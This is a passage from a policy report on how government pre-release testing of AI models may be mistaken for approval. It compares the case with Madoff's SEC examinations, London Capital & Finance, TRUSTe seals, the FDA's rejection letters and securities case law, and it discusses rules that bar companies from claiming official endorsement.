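Other experiments that Cymek reviews had worse results. In a simulated chemical plant, people who shared the job of checking an automated system checked less than people working alone, and in one study two people together verified no more of the system's decisions than one person did. In a document-checking experiment, the second reader spent less time and missed more errors, but only when the first reader had been highly reliable rather than poor. Most buyers will see a government institute as a highly reliable first reader.

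These studies are the clearest evidence that people take less care when someone else has checked, because the researchers timed or counted the checks. They also suggest that seeing a good result may do more harm than just knowing that someone is testing. But both inspectors in a pair were looking for the same targets, while a buyer and a government tester mostly look for different ones. A buyer also has more to lose than a volunteer in a laboratory. *Lean back or lean in?*, which is about people who work with robots, argues that loafing becomes likely when nobody can attribute the outcome to a particular team member. After an AI failure, the buyer, the developer and the testers could each blame the others, although a hospital whose patient is injured will find it hard to avoid blame.

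### Madoff and the SEC's examinations

Bernard Madoff's investment business was a Ponzi scheme, which pays existing investors with money from new ones. Between 1992 and his confession in December 2008, the SEC received six substantial complaints about the business, carried out three examinations and two investigations, and missed the fraud. *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009) summarised the findings of the SEC's inspector general for a Senate committee. The inspector general found that the agency had never checked with an independent third party that Madoff was making the trades he reported.

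According to Kotz, Madoff told potential investors, without being asked, that the SEC had examined his operations, and he cited the examinations again when people hesitated. This reassured some who had been unsure, and the examinations "had the effect of encouraging additional individuals and entities to invest with him".

This is strong evidence of reliance, but it is less clear that anyone took less care. Kotz describes Madoff calming doubts that arose while investors were doing their checks, so at least some of them had looked into the business, become suspicious, and then trusted the SEC's name over what they had found. The result is the same as if they had never checked, but the remedy is different, because these investors needed to know what the examiners had looked for. In 2004 and 2005 that was mainly front-running, in which a trader buys or sells ahead of customers' orders, and an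 examiner looking for front-running takes it for granted that the trades exist.

Other investors remained careful. Kotz found that numerous private firms, with no power to demand documents, did basic checks and decided that investing with Madoff was unwise. They had noticed the same warning signs that the SEC considered and dismissed. Employees of one firm that had money with Madoff worked out from public information that he could not be trading as many options as he claimed, because the exchange did not handle enough of them. Kotz's testimony doesn't compare the checks made by investors who had heard about the SEC's examinations with the checks made by those who hadn't, so it can't show that the examinations made people less careful. We also can't tell from this case whether official contact makes a company careless, since Madoff was deceiving people on purpose.

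### London Capital & Finance

London Capital & Finance (LCF) was a British firm that sold mini-bonds, essentially IOUs that pay a fixed rate of interest. It said it would lend the money to small businesses. The FCA had authorised the firm, but issuing the bonds was not a regulated activity. LCF's business plan, which the FCA received, put its income from regulated business in 2015 and 2016 at £0. The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *The Financial Conduct Authority's Regulation of London Capital & Finance plc* (2021) reports that when LCF collapsed in January 2019, it had sold bonds worth £237 million to 11,625 investors. The administrators warned that investors might recover as little as 20%.

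Gloster (2020), a former appeal judge, concluded in *Report of the Independent Investigation into the Financial Conduct Authority’s Regulation* that authorisation had given London Capital & Finance (LCF) "a badge of respectability", which played a crucial role in attracting money. Authorisation is a formal decision and so a stronger signal than any informal comment. But LCF's investors assumed it covered a product that it did not, and a buyer can make the same mistake with a test result.

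A substantial proportion of the bondholders who wrote to Gloster said they would not have invested if the FCA had not regulated the firm. This is direct testimony that they relied on regulation, but only about 1,000 people wrote in, and they did so after the loss, when most of them hoped for compensation. LCF's sales also rose significantly after November 2017, when it began offering its bonds in a tax-free savings account known as an ISA. LCF was already authorised by then, so authorisation alone can't explain the increase, although some bondholders took the ISA as a further sign of official scrutiny.

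Some careful bondholders telephoned the FCA or looked LCF up in its public register, which did not make clear that the bonds were unregulated. Gloster found that call handlers sometimes reassured callers about the bonds purely because the firm was authorised, and in a few cases wrongly told them that the official compensation scheme covered their money. The check could not correct the bondholders' mistake because they checked with the regulator whose name had attracted them. A buyer who responds to a developer's claim by asking AISI whether it tested the model could end up in the same position if AISI says yes and nothing more.

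According to the FCA's chair, Charles Randell, LCF's customers had also received warnings that the bonds were neither regulated nor protected. He told the committee that it would be inappropriate to blame them for not heeding the warnings. The committee thought a "halo effect" was inevitable as long as authorised firms also do unregulated business.

The government decided to compensate most of the bondholders, but only for 80% of what they had invested, up to £68,000 each. It wanted to avoid giving the impression that it would cover losses on bad investments in future. It was guarding against the kind of moral hazard in which someone else bears the cost, but it had not concluded that LCF's investors had counted on a rescue.

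### Do weaker companies want the signal most?

After LCF collapsed, the Financial Conduct Authority announced a "use it or lose it" exercise. Firms that had earned nothing from regulated business for a year would risk losing their authorisation. One purpose was to reduce the risk of firms holding a permission "purely to add credibility to their unregulated activities". Evidence on how often weak companies seek credibility this way comes from another field, the trust seals that websites display.

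*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examined about half a million popular websites. The best-known trust seal came from TRUSTe, a private company that relied largely on what applicants said about themselves. Edelman checked how the sites actually behaved using data from SiteAdvisor, whose software signed up for mailing lists, downloaded programs and recorded which sites sent junk mail or installed spyware. By this measure, 50 of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without it.

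A seal is informative only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. But here, about 0.17% of trustworthy sites had a TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. The difference persisted when Edelman allowed for a site's popularity and looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail the tests.

TRUSTe (2006) had already rejected an earlier version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to change something first. Both sides could be right. Suppose 20% of the sites that want a seal are untrustworthy, compared with 5% of the rest. If the certifier reformed 60% of the untrustworthy applicants, it would do a lot of good, but 8% of its members would still be untrustworthy, and a user who preferred sites with the seal would be choosing from the worse group.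 In TRUSTe's case, the reforms may not have helped much with what Edelman measured, because its rules did not restrict junk mail or software downloads.

The study can't fully separate adverse selection from moral hazard, because the figures would look the same if sites behaved well until they had the seal and then relaxed. Edelman also found that the share of untrustworthy sites among TRUSTe's members rose from none of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006, but judged the early members by their later behaviour. All of these results are based on data from SiteAdvisor, and Edelman disclosed a seat on its advisory board.

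A stricter seal, BBBOnLine's, did better, with only three of its 287 sites in the study (1%) untrustworthy. These numbers are too small to show that the seal picked out better sites. Among sites with downloads or sign-up forms, the estimate suggested that those with the seal were less trustworthy, though the result was not statistically significant. BBBOnLine evaluated applicants in detail, which led to a backlog, and it later closed the scheme to new applicants.

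AISI is less exposed to this problem than TRUSTe was. A website could apply to TRUSTe and pay up to $7,999 a year for the seal, whereas AISI chooses which models to test. But a developer that expects its model to do badly can refuse the test. Government-tested models may therefore be better or worse than the rest, and the fact that they were tested doesn't show which.

### Are agencies slow to change their minds?

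TRUSTe rarely revoked a seal. Edelman cites only two revocations in its first ten years, and 3,416 complaints from January 2003 on, none of which led TRUSTe to require a change at a member site. TRUSTe had a reason to be lenient, since the sites it certified paid its fees.

Public agencies have also been slow to act. The FCA repeatedly received documents showing that LCF had no regulated income, and it had the power to reconsider the firm's permissions, but it left them in place. One person called the FCA at least 15 times between July 2016 and February 2018 with detailed concerns. New City Agenda's *London Capital & Finance* adds that the FCA intervened six times over misleading LCF promotions and kept it confidential each time, so investors could see that LCF was authorised but not that the FCA had intervened.

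Neither Gloster nor Kotz says that officials were reluctant to admit a mistake. Gloster blames unclear policies, poor training and a habit of ignoring whatever lay outside the regulated business. Kotz blames inexperienced staff, bad planning and a failure to follow up Madoff's contradictory answers. The FDA, by contrast, reversed its policy on antibody tests within seven weeks, once the harm was obvious. These cases show that agencies can keep a favourable position after the facts no longer support it, but they are weak evidence that giving a favourable view makes an agency slow to change it.

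### Does early advice improve products?

But informal feedback also gives developers a chance to fix faults early, and drug regulators have more experience of this than anyone testing AI. Before an American company asks permission to try a new drug on people, it can meet the FDA to discuss its plans. *The basics of preclinical drug development for neurodegenerative disease indications* claims that such a meeting greatly improves the chance that the trial will start on schedule. That would save the company time, but it doesn't show that the meeting makes the drug safer.

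China has encouraged similar meetings since 2018. *Advanced therapy medicinal products in China* credits reviewers' feedback with a marked fall in the share of trial applications that the regulator rejected. However, in the same year China also cut the time limit for reviewing these applications from 90 days to 60 and introduced implied licences. Those changes, or companies' growing experience, could partly explain the fall.

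Comparing companies that took advice with companies that didn't is no easier. *A Decade of Marketing Authorization Applications of Anticancer Drugs* found that 78 applicants for European approval had at least one advice meeting with the regulator and 18 had none. Most of the drugs developed without this advice were not new in their class, so their developers could learn from earlier products. If these drugs were easier to get approved, advice would look useless or even harmful, only because the companies with the hardest problems had asked for it. Advice could also look more useful than it is, since a well-managed company may be more likely both to ask for advice and to succeed without it. The studies of the British sandbox faced the same difficulty in measuring its effect on companies' funding.

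There is good reason to think that advice could help. Pennings, Boruah and Zwiers (2026), in *Clinical evidence deficiencies drive CHMP negative opinions and pre-opinion withdrawals*, examined 47 European drug applications that failed between 2021 and 2025. Of the 31 that companies withdrew before a decision, 23 had serious problems with the design of their studies. A regulator can point out such problems before a trial starts, while they can still be fixed. However, all three authors work for a consultancy that advises drug companies, and the study covered only failures, so it can't show how many of them advice would have prevented.

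A lottery would give a clearer answer. If more companies wanted early meetings than officials could hold, the agency could choose among them at random. Any later difference between the products of companies that got meetings and those that didn't would probably be due to the meetings. An agency could do the same with AI developers, but only a handful of companies make the most capable models, far too few for a reliable comparison.

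The drug evidence also supports early feedback more than late feedback. Advice on a trial comes before the company has spent its money, whereas AISI finished testing Claude Opus 4.5 only days before its release. If the benefit comes from early contact, a test in the last week before a launch may do little good while still giving the company something to advertise.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that third-party assessment gives developers an incentive to make their models safer. A developer that expects outsiders to find a flaw has a reason to find it first. If this incentive reduced the share of flawed models in the worked example from 10% to 8%, harm would be 3.2% even if buyers stopped checking. The argument is plausible, especially when the outsiders will publish what they find. A developer that expects a private report and a chance to fix flaws quietly has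 less to fear, and might reasonably leave some of the testing to the government.

Anthropic already does this with nuclear risks, which is probably sensible because US officials know more about nuclear weapons than it does. Researchers could look for less sensible cases in developers' system cards, which list the tests each company ran itself. If a company cut back its own tests for the dangers a government had begun to test for, but not for other dangers, it would be relying on the government. To tell whether it had also become less careful, researchers would need to know whether the government's tests were as good as the ones they replaced.

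## What happens when only the company reports what the regulator said?

When a company alone decides what to publish about its dealings with a regulator, outsiders mostly hear what suits it. American drug companies, for example, left out 86% of the FDA's reasons when the agency refused to approve their products. US securities law sometimes requires a company to disclose a regulator's doubts, but this protects investors and does little for customers. People who buy AI products have a similar problem, because government testers publish only some of their results and developers choose what to add.

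### When silence is bad news

A company can leave out part of the feedback without meaning to deceive anyone. Suppose a government tester privately tells a developer that its model resisted 19 of 20 attacks. The sales staff will want to advertise the 19 it resisted, and the security staff will have good reasons not to describe the one that succeeded.

In theory, buyers can protect themselves by treating silence as bad news, provided they know that a test took place and that the developer is free to publish the result. Suppose a government tests every model and privately gives each developer a score, and the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If nobody published, buyers would assume that each model had scored 50, the average, so every developer with more than 50 would gain by publishing. Buyers would then assume that the remaining silent developers had scored 25, so a developer with 40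 would gain by publishing too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the developer with the worst score has no reason to publish.

The argument breaks down when buyers can't tell which models were tested. Suppose the government picks 300 of 400 models at random and doesn't name them. The 100 untested models average 50, and their developers have no score to publish. Buyers will assume that any model without a published score is average for that group, so developers whose models scored below the group's average will withhold their scores. The cutoff here is 33. About 100 tested models score less than that, with an average of 17, and together with the untested models they average 33, so buyers will assume a score of 33 even for a model that scored 5.

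More generally, let *q* be the share of models tested, let scores run evenly from 0 to 1, and let *c* be the cutoff. Since *c* equals the average of the silent models,

*c* = [(1 − *q*)/2 + *qc*²/2] / [(1 − *q*) + *qc*], which gives *c* = √(1 − *q*) / (1 + √(1 − *q*)).

If the government tests half of the models, developers with scores up to 41 out of 100 can hide their results, but if it tests 99%, only those with scores below 9 can. A public list of tested models would therefore expose many of the bad results, even without scores.

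Buyers of AI often lack such a list. AISI tests only some models, and for part of 2026 the US administration asked American developers not to show AISI new ones. In May the Commerce Department removed details of its testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI*. Even a buyer who knows about a test may not know whether the developer can publish the result, since findings about nuclear weapons may stay secret even when they are favorable. Developers can also publish only the best of five scores, and a buyer who doesn't know how many there were won't notice that the others are missing.

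### What drug companies left out

When the FDA reviews a drug and cannot approve it, it sends the company a complete response letter that lists the problems and often suggests fixes. Unlike informal feedback, this letter is a formal decision, but until 2025 the FDA generally kept letters about unapproved drugs confidential, so investors and patients had to rely on the company's account.

Peter Lurie and five colleagues at the FDA, who could read the letters, divided 61 sent between August 2008 and June 2013 into separate statements and looked for the same statements in the companies' press releases. The BMJ published their study in 2015. The table gives the main results, as reported by Gaffney (2015), in *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency When Drugs are Rejected*.

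| What the FDA told the companies | Number in the letters | Number also in press releases |
|---|---|---|
| Statements of any kind | 687 | 93 (14%) |
| Statements about whether the drug worked | 191 | 30 (16%) |
| Statements about safety | 150 | 22 (15%) |
| Letters calling for a new trial of safety or efficacy | 32 | 19 (59%) |
| Letters reporting more deaths among treated patients | 7 | 1 (14%) |

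Companies issued no press release for 11 of the 61 letters, and for another 13 the release matched nothing in the letter, so in 24 cases the company's press releases gave the public none of the FDA's reasons. Rapaport (2015) covered the study for Reuters Health in *Public Rarely Knows Why FDA Rejects New Drugs*. Doshi (2015) pointed out in *The many problems of the research enterprise* that no company published the letter itself.

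The 14% figure makes the companies look worse than they were in one respect, because it counts every statement equally. The average letter contained 11 statements, and a press release that included two decisive ones and omitted nine minor ones could have informed investors quite well. Companies were much more likely to mention that they needed a new trial, which is expensive and causes long delays, but 13 of the 32 that needed one left this out. Some of the differences in death rates may have been due to chance, but a patient thinking of joining the next trial would want to know about them.

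Trade secrets explain little of what companies left out. Companies mentioned 15% of the regulator's statements about safety and efficacy and 12% of its other statements, which included those about manufacturing problems. If they had mainly been protecting secret processes, they should have been far more open about safety and efficacy.

The researchers worked for the FDA, which had considered publishing the letters, and outsiders could not check their coding because the documents were confidential. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021), a later study also by FDA staff, found even less disclosure at an earlier stage. It examined 103 letters in which the agency declined to begin a full review because an application was incomplete. Companies disclosed 16 of the letters and 35 of the 644 reasons in them (5%), even counting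 vague or partial mentions. Companies announce 88% of their applications for new drugs, according to earlier research cited in the paper, so an investor would usually hear that a company had applied but rarely that the FDA had sent the application back.

Companies with shares listed in the US disclosed 14 of their 42 letters (33%). Private companies disclosed one of 35 (3%), and the company that disclosed it was preparing to list its shares. Securities law most likely explains the difference, although listed companies also face more questions from analysts and journalists. Large companies disclosed 10% of their letters and small ones 22%. There are too few letters to be sure that company size makes a difference, but a large company with many products could reasonably think that one setback mattered little to its investors.

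In 27 of the 103 letters, the FDA noted that the company had failed to follow advice or address problems the agency had raised before the application. This feedback was private, so companies could ignore it without anyone outside noticing.

### The FDA starts publishing

On 10 July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters, citing Lurie's study as a reason. The release disclosed less than it seemed to, because all the letters concerned drugs that the agency had later approved and, as Wicks and Butler (2025) pointed out in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy*, the vast majority were already public.

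The bigger change came that September, when the FDA released 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new letters promptly. It would remove trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal details, but leave the companies' names. One aim was to ensure that companies gave investors "complete and contextualized information". In roughly two dozen cases, publication seems to have been the first public sign that the application existed, according to Hogan Lovells' *(Update) FDA releasing CRLs for unapproved drugs and biologics*.

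Some companies changed their behaviour. In February 2026 the biotechnology company Disc published the FDA's letter rejecting its drug when it announced the rejection (BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*). No company in Lurie's sample had done this, though Disc gave up little if the FDA was going to publish the letter anyway. The law firm Debevoise's *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026) advised drug companies to assume that every letter would become public and to avoid "omissions and selective characterizations". Nobody seems to have repeated Lurie's comparison yet, so it is unclear how much more companies now disclose.

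The policy has also been unsteady. In April 2026 an unnamed drug company petitioned the FDA to give companies advance notice and a chance to propose redactions, and the agency stopped publishing. In July it confirmed the pause, then posted 14 more letters within days (Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters* (2026)). In October an official wrote in FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026) that companies' omissions risked "misleading patients and investors alike". By November the disclosures appeared to have stopped again, according to Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026). An investor who finds no letter about a drug now cannot rule out that the FDA refused it and hasn't posted the letter.

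### When investors can sue

American securities law forbids companies to mislead investors, including with half-truths. Silence is usually lawful unless a specific rule requires disclosure, so a lawsuit normally depends on something the company did say. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that even an honest opinion can mislead if the company leaves out facts that conflict with what a reasonable investor would take from the opinion. But investors must also read a statement together with its "hedges, disclaimers, and apparently conflicting information", and allow for the customs of the industry (Simpson Thacher's *Second Circuit Under Omnicare Issuers Need Not Disclose Every Piece of Information* (2016)).

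The Second Circuit applied this to a regulator's private doubts in *Tongue v. Sanofi* (2016). Sanofi was developing Lemtrada, a multiple sclerosis drug, and told investors that it expected FDA approval. The investors alleged in their complaint that the FDA had repeatedly expressed concern about the company's single-blind trials, in which either the patients or the researchers know who received which treatment. The FDA had encouraged Sanofi to use double-blind trials, in which neither group knows.

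Sanofi won. The court held that the company did not have to disclose the FDA's feedback "merely because it tended to cut against their projections", as quoted in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Omnicare* (2016). The investors were sophisticated, and the FDA had long been public about its preference for double-blind trials, according to the summary in Justia's *In re Sanofi Sec. Litig., No. 15-588 (2d Cir. 2016)* (2016). The court also saw no serious conflict between the FDA's interim comments and Sanofi's optimism. A company can hear a regulator's objections and still honestly expect to overcome them.

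Arena Pharmaceuticals did worse in the Ninth Circuit in *Schueneman v. Arena*, also in 2016. By 2007, it had early results from a study in which rats given its weight-loss drug, lorcaserin, developed tumours. Arena argued that the cause did not apply to humans. The FDA let the human trials continue but demanded further tests and reports every two months, and described the exchange as "highly unusual" (Midpage's *Carl Schwartz v. Arena Pharmaceuticals* (2016)). In public, Arena said that all the animal studies completed so far supported its case for approval (Mondaq's *Schueneman v. Arena Pharmaceuticals, Inc*). Its shares fell 40% in a day when investors learned about the rat study from a briefing document for the FDA's advisory panel.

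The Ninth Circuit let the investors' lawsuit go ahead but did not decide that Arena had committed fraud. Because Arena had cited the animal studies as support, it had a duty to disclose the one that worried the FDA, even if it reasonably believed the worry was unfounded (Orrick's *Ninth Circuit Smells a Rat and Reinstates Claim*). The company's view had some support, since independent pathologists later found that it had over-reported the tumours, and the FDA approved the drug in 2012 (Courthouse News). In 2020 the FDA asked the drug's owner at the time to withdraw it, after a large trial found slightly more cancers among people taking it.

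The two rulings are compatible. Sanofi made a forecast, and investors know that forecasts usually involve weighing some contrary evidence. Arena told investors what a whole group of studies showed, and left out the study that showed something else. A company that makes an optimistic prediction can therefore keep a fair amount of a regulator's feedback to itself, but has to be more careful when it describes the evidence.

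A regulator's criticism does not prove that a company misled anyone. In *Sneed v. Talphera* (2025), the Ninth Circuit dismissed a case over a drug company's slogan, although the FDA had objected to the marketing. The court found that an FDA warning letter was not "dispositive or even necessarily probative" of a false statement, according to *Ninth Circuit Deems Company’s Snappy Slogan Inadequate Support for Securities Fraud* (2025) by Cooley, which represented the company.

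### A listed AI developer

No court seems to have applied these rules to government tests of an AI model, so what follows is an inference. Suppose AISI privately tells a listed developer that a model's safeguards need work, and the developer then tells investors that it expects to release the model in the spring. This resembles *Sanofi*. The developer probably has no duty to mention the comment if it honestly expects to fix the safeguards in time, because investors should know that testers often find faults.

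If the developer instead writes that "all outside testing supports the strength of our safeguards", when AISI has broken them and the fault remains, the case is close to *Arena*. The developer would probably have to mention the failure even if it thought the attack unrealistic.

A plain statement that "AISI tested the model before release" is harder to judge. In a passage about safety, it could suggest that AISI found nothing serious. But investors have to read statements in context, and AISI has said publicly that its tests do not establish that a model is safe. A developer that had encouraged people to overrate the tests might then benefit from a disclaimer AISI wrote to prevent that.

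The omitted fact also has to be important to a reasonable investor. A company cannot sell a new drug in the US without FDA approval, so the agency's doubts directly affect the company's income. AISI cannot stop a release, and one bad result may make little difference to the value of a company with dozens of products. An American official's doubts would have mattered more in the summer of 2026, when the government was delaying releases.

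These rules protect people who trade securities, so hospitals and schools that bought the model could not use them and would need to rely on their contracts or on consumer law. The ban on fraud also covers private sales of shares, but a private developer doesn't have to file the regular public reports in which a listed company discusses its risks.

### Who publishes the results of AI tests?

AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential and publishes only a selection of its results. Its publications can fill gaps in a developer's account, as its case study on Claude Opus 4.5 did. But when AISI publishes nothing about a model, a buyer cannot tell whether the findings were dangerous, the staff were busy or there was little to report.

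In the US, the government has itself restricted publication. In June 2026 The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out that month's executive order (relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). On 30 June Republican Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials asking them to let CAISI publish again (*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that open findings helped other researchers, and that CAISI's work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. In August a Democratic congressman asked the Commerce Department to justify blocking the reports (Khanna, 2026).

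The halt was either partial or temporary, because NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. Khanna complained that the centre was refusing to publish findings about content manipulation by Chinese AI, so its reporting on foreign models may also be incomplete. If it publishes flaws in Chinese models but not in American ones, a buyer comparing the two will see more faults in the Chinese models, regardless of which are safer.

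According to Budd, the executive order adds another restriction by letting the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the classified assessments with developers and researchers. The government's testing framework is also unpublished, so a developer might be unable to report its own results in full even if it wanted to.

Private assessors working inside AI companies have clearer terms. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.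 These organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These assessors are not official bodies, so no one should take their reports to mean that a government approved the model. The terms are still a useful comparison, because the assessor writes the public account and the developer can only cut it. This is much better than a press release, because readers can ask about a line they see blacked out but can't see what a company left out of its own statement.

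The effect of these powers depends on how the companies use them. The FDA decides what to remove from its own letters, and a drug company petitioned it only for notice and a chance to propose redactions. Anthropic and OpenAI, however, can remove passages from reports about themselves. A word such as "narrow" limits what they remove only if the assessor will object in public and risk losing access later.

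A delay can do as much harm as a redaction. The FDA published the letters in Chahal's study a median of 34 months after sending them, too late to help a patient decide whether to wait for the drug. AI developers often replace a model within months, so even with a short delay, the report could appear after buyers have signed their contracts.

### Is the secrecy worth its cost?

Security is the best reason for keeping some results private. If a tester finds a way to make a model help with a biological weapon, publishing the method would help attackers, at least until the developer fixes the fault. Publishing only that the safeguards failed, and whether the developer has repaired them, would be less dangerous. For a weapon this serious, though, even knowing that an attack exists might encourage people to look for it.

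Trade secrets are a weaker reason, because an agency can usually remove them. In the published drug letters, the FDA often redacted manufacturing details extensively but left much of its criticism of the clinical evidence readable. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wrote that the agency had held back the letters because redacting them would need too many staff, not because companies objected (Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*). Redaction would burden a small testing institute more than it does the FDA. The institute might also have to hide the fact that a model exists until the developer announces it.

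AISI's worry about gaming applies mainly to the test questions. A developer that knew them could train its model to answer them well without making it any safer. Publishing a score and a general description of the test reveals much less. NIST, for example, publishes face-recognition scores without releasing all the photographs it uses.

The hardest objection to answer is that publication makes companies less candid. Eva Temkin, a lawyer who spoke at a drug industry meeting in June 2026, argued that prompt release of the FDA's letters broke the agency's own rules and could hinder its discussions with companies (Eglovitch (2026), in *Expert*). European experience suggests that drug regulators can publish their reasons and still do their work. The European Medicines Agency has to publish its reasons for refusing a drug (Clinical Research News, *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by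 the FDA*, 2015), and companies continue to apply to it.

But drug companies have to deal with the regulator to sell a drug, whereas AI developers can withdraw AISI's access. If AISI published every bad result, a developer that expected one could refuse the test, and AISI might never find the flaw.

Secrecy, however, lets other companies repeat mistakes that the regulator has already seen. The FDA complained in 2025 that drug companies kept making similar errors because they could not learn from one another's rejected applications. An AI developer could likewise leave a weakness in its model after AISI had found the same one in a competitor's, and a hospital choosing between the two models would not know to ask about it.

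## Which rules keep feedback separate from approval?

Some laws forbid companies from claiming official approval, some agencies attach conditions to the letters they send, and some sandbox schemes define in advance how much weight a regulator's feedback carries. The bans are old and cheap, but regulators seem to use them rarely. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) wrote an unusually thorough set of conditions in January 2025 and withdrew it four months later. The EU's AI Act takes almost the opposite approach, giving sandbox feedback some legal weight. A large group of researchers would prefer formal audits, though the most reliable kinds don't exist yet.

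### Laws against claiming approval

A company that sells securities to the American public must normally file documents with the government first, and a buyer could easily mistake the filing for a government recommendation. Congress addressed this risk in the Securities Act of 1933 and, a year later, in section 26 of the Securities Exchange Act, titled *Unlawful representations* in the U.S. Code.

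Section 26 has two parts. Under the first, nothing the SEC does or fails to do means that it has "passed upon the merits of, or given approval to, any security", and examining a report does not mean the SEC has found it accurate. The second part makes it unlawful to tell a possible buyer or seller otherwise. Because the section covers failures to act, a company that presented a no-action letter as approval of its shares would probably violate it.

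Section 208(a) of the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers people instead of securities. Under this section, titled *General prohibitions* in the U.S. Code, a registered adviser may not "represent or imply in any manner whatsoever" that a US agency has approved them or judged their abilities. The next subsection still lets advisers say they are registered, if this is true and they don't misrepresent what registration means.

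The FDA has had a similar rule since 1977 for medical devices that go through the short equivalence review, as Lora Lohr's pacemaker wire did. Passing this review "does not in any way denote official approval", according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Misbranding by reference to premarket notification*. A company that "creates an impression of official approval" by citing the review has misbranded the device, even if every statement in its advertisement is true.

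Suppose these rules covered AISI's tests of AI models. A company that called its model "approved by AISI" in a brochure would break all of them. The rule for advisers would allow "AISI tested this model before release", as long as the company didn't exaggerate the test. But putting the same sentence in a row of safety certificates could break the device rule, because buyers would probably mistake the test for another certificate. The device rule therefore comes closest to forbidding implied endorsement. It is also the hardest for an honest company to be sure of obeying, because the company has to guess what impression readers will form.

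### How often regulators use the bans

The SEC has had other laws to use against companies that invented its approval. In October 2018 it obtained an emergency court order against Blockvest, a cryptocurrency company that falsely claimed the SEC's approval and used its seal. The founder had also made up a "Blockchain Exchange Commission" with the same address as the SEC's headquarters. The agency relied on the laws against fraud and unregistered sales, not on section 26, according to the SEC's *Blockvest, LLC and Reginald Buddy Ringgold, III a/k/a Rasool Abdul Rahim El* (2018). Crowdfund Insider's *Court Orders Blockvest to Pay $696K Penalty for Unregistered Securities Offering* reports that the court eventually ordered the company and its founder to pay about $696,000 in penalties, profits and interest.

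In August 2026 the SEC charged 38 supposed advisory firms with lying in documents they had filed with it. Websites promoting some of them displayed fake certificates of SEC registration. The charges in the SEC's *False Forms ADV Filings* (2026) do not include a violation of section 208(a). That ban probably couldn't have reached these firms, because it restrains only registered advisers who exaggerate their status, and the 38 had filed as advisers exempt from registration.

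The FDA has occasionally cited its device rule in warning letters. A search by the law firm Goodwin (2022) found four such letters since 2017, and another thirteen that cited a related rule against presenting a company's registration as approval. Together, that is about three citations a year.

The rule already applies to medical devices that use AI. AGG's *AI Claims — Yay or Oy?*, a law firm's commentary on one warning letter, advises companies to avoid the phrases "FDA approved", "FDA certified" and "FDA registered" where they could imply a higher level of review. In another case AGG describes, the FDA objected that a device was cleared, not approved. The firm adds that the FDA's device centre does not often send warning letters about advertising.

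The small number of letters could mean that most companies obey the rules, or that few officials read advertisements. Some evidence for the second explanation comes from the pandemic, when an FDA official complained that manufacturers and distributors were using registration certificates, some with the agency's logo, to suggest that it had reviewed their products (quoted in Coalition for Healthcare Communication, *FDA Cracks Down on “FDA-registered” Device Certificate Claims*). Neither the letters nor the complaint shows whether the bans change what buyers believe.

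A ban takes an agency little effort until it has to enforce it, but honest companies may stop mentioning tests at all, which would deprive buyers of a true and sometimes useful fact. The bigger weakness is that a ban on companies' claims doesn't stop anyone else from making them. Newspapers, lawyers and a foreign regulator helped spread the misreading of the Justice Department's Wi-Fi letter. The first part of section 26 is more useful against that kind of mistake because it settles what the official act means, no matter who describes it. Few investors will read that provision, but a judge would apply it.

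General consumer law already forbids deceptive claims about AI, and the Federal Trade Commission has used it against Evolv and IntelliVision. A specific ban would mainly save time. The Commission normally has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers, whereas under the device rule a whole class of claims automatically counts as misleading.

### The CFPB's conditions

An agency can also use its letter to restrict what a company says. After its trouble with Upstart and Payactiv, the CFPB adopted this approach in its *Policy Statement on No-Action Letters*, which took effect on 10 January 2025.

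The bureau gave several reasons. Outside observers appeared to have read Upstart's letter as an endorsement of its model as complying with the law against lending discrimination. An independent monitor later detected significant disparities in the model's approvals of Black applicants. Upstart had also become a market leader after receiving the letter, although competitors had similar models, and Payactiv had received an approval that no other company in its business had. The bureau cited only one academic paper as evidence of the misreading and didn't show that the letter had caused Upstart's success.

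The new policy had these main conditions:

- The recipient may not advertise the letter. The bureau called such advertising "inherently deceptive".
- The letter must state that it is not an endorsement, draws no legal conclusions and covers only the product described in the application.
- It expires after two years, and lapses at once if the company materially changes the product without an approved modification.
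- The bureau invites the applicant's competitors to apply, and will not approve a letter on any topic for one firm alone.
- It posts every application for 60 days of public comment.
- Companies that have faced an enforcement action under consumer finance law in the past five years may not apply.

The bureau's policy used many disclaimers to try to stop others from drawing conclusions from a letter, but it also made the letter more dependable for the recipient. A company could "reasonably rely" on the letter's commitments. If the bureau ended the letter, it would not normally punish past conduct that the letter had covered, and it could allow six months to wind the product down.

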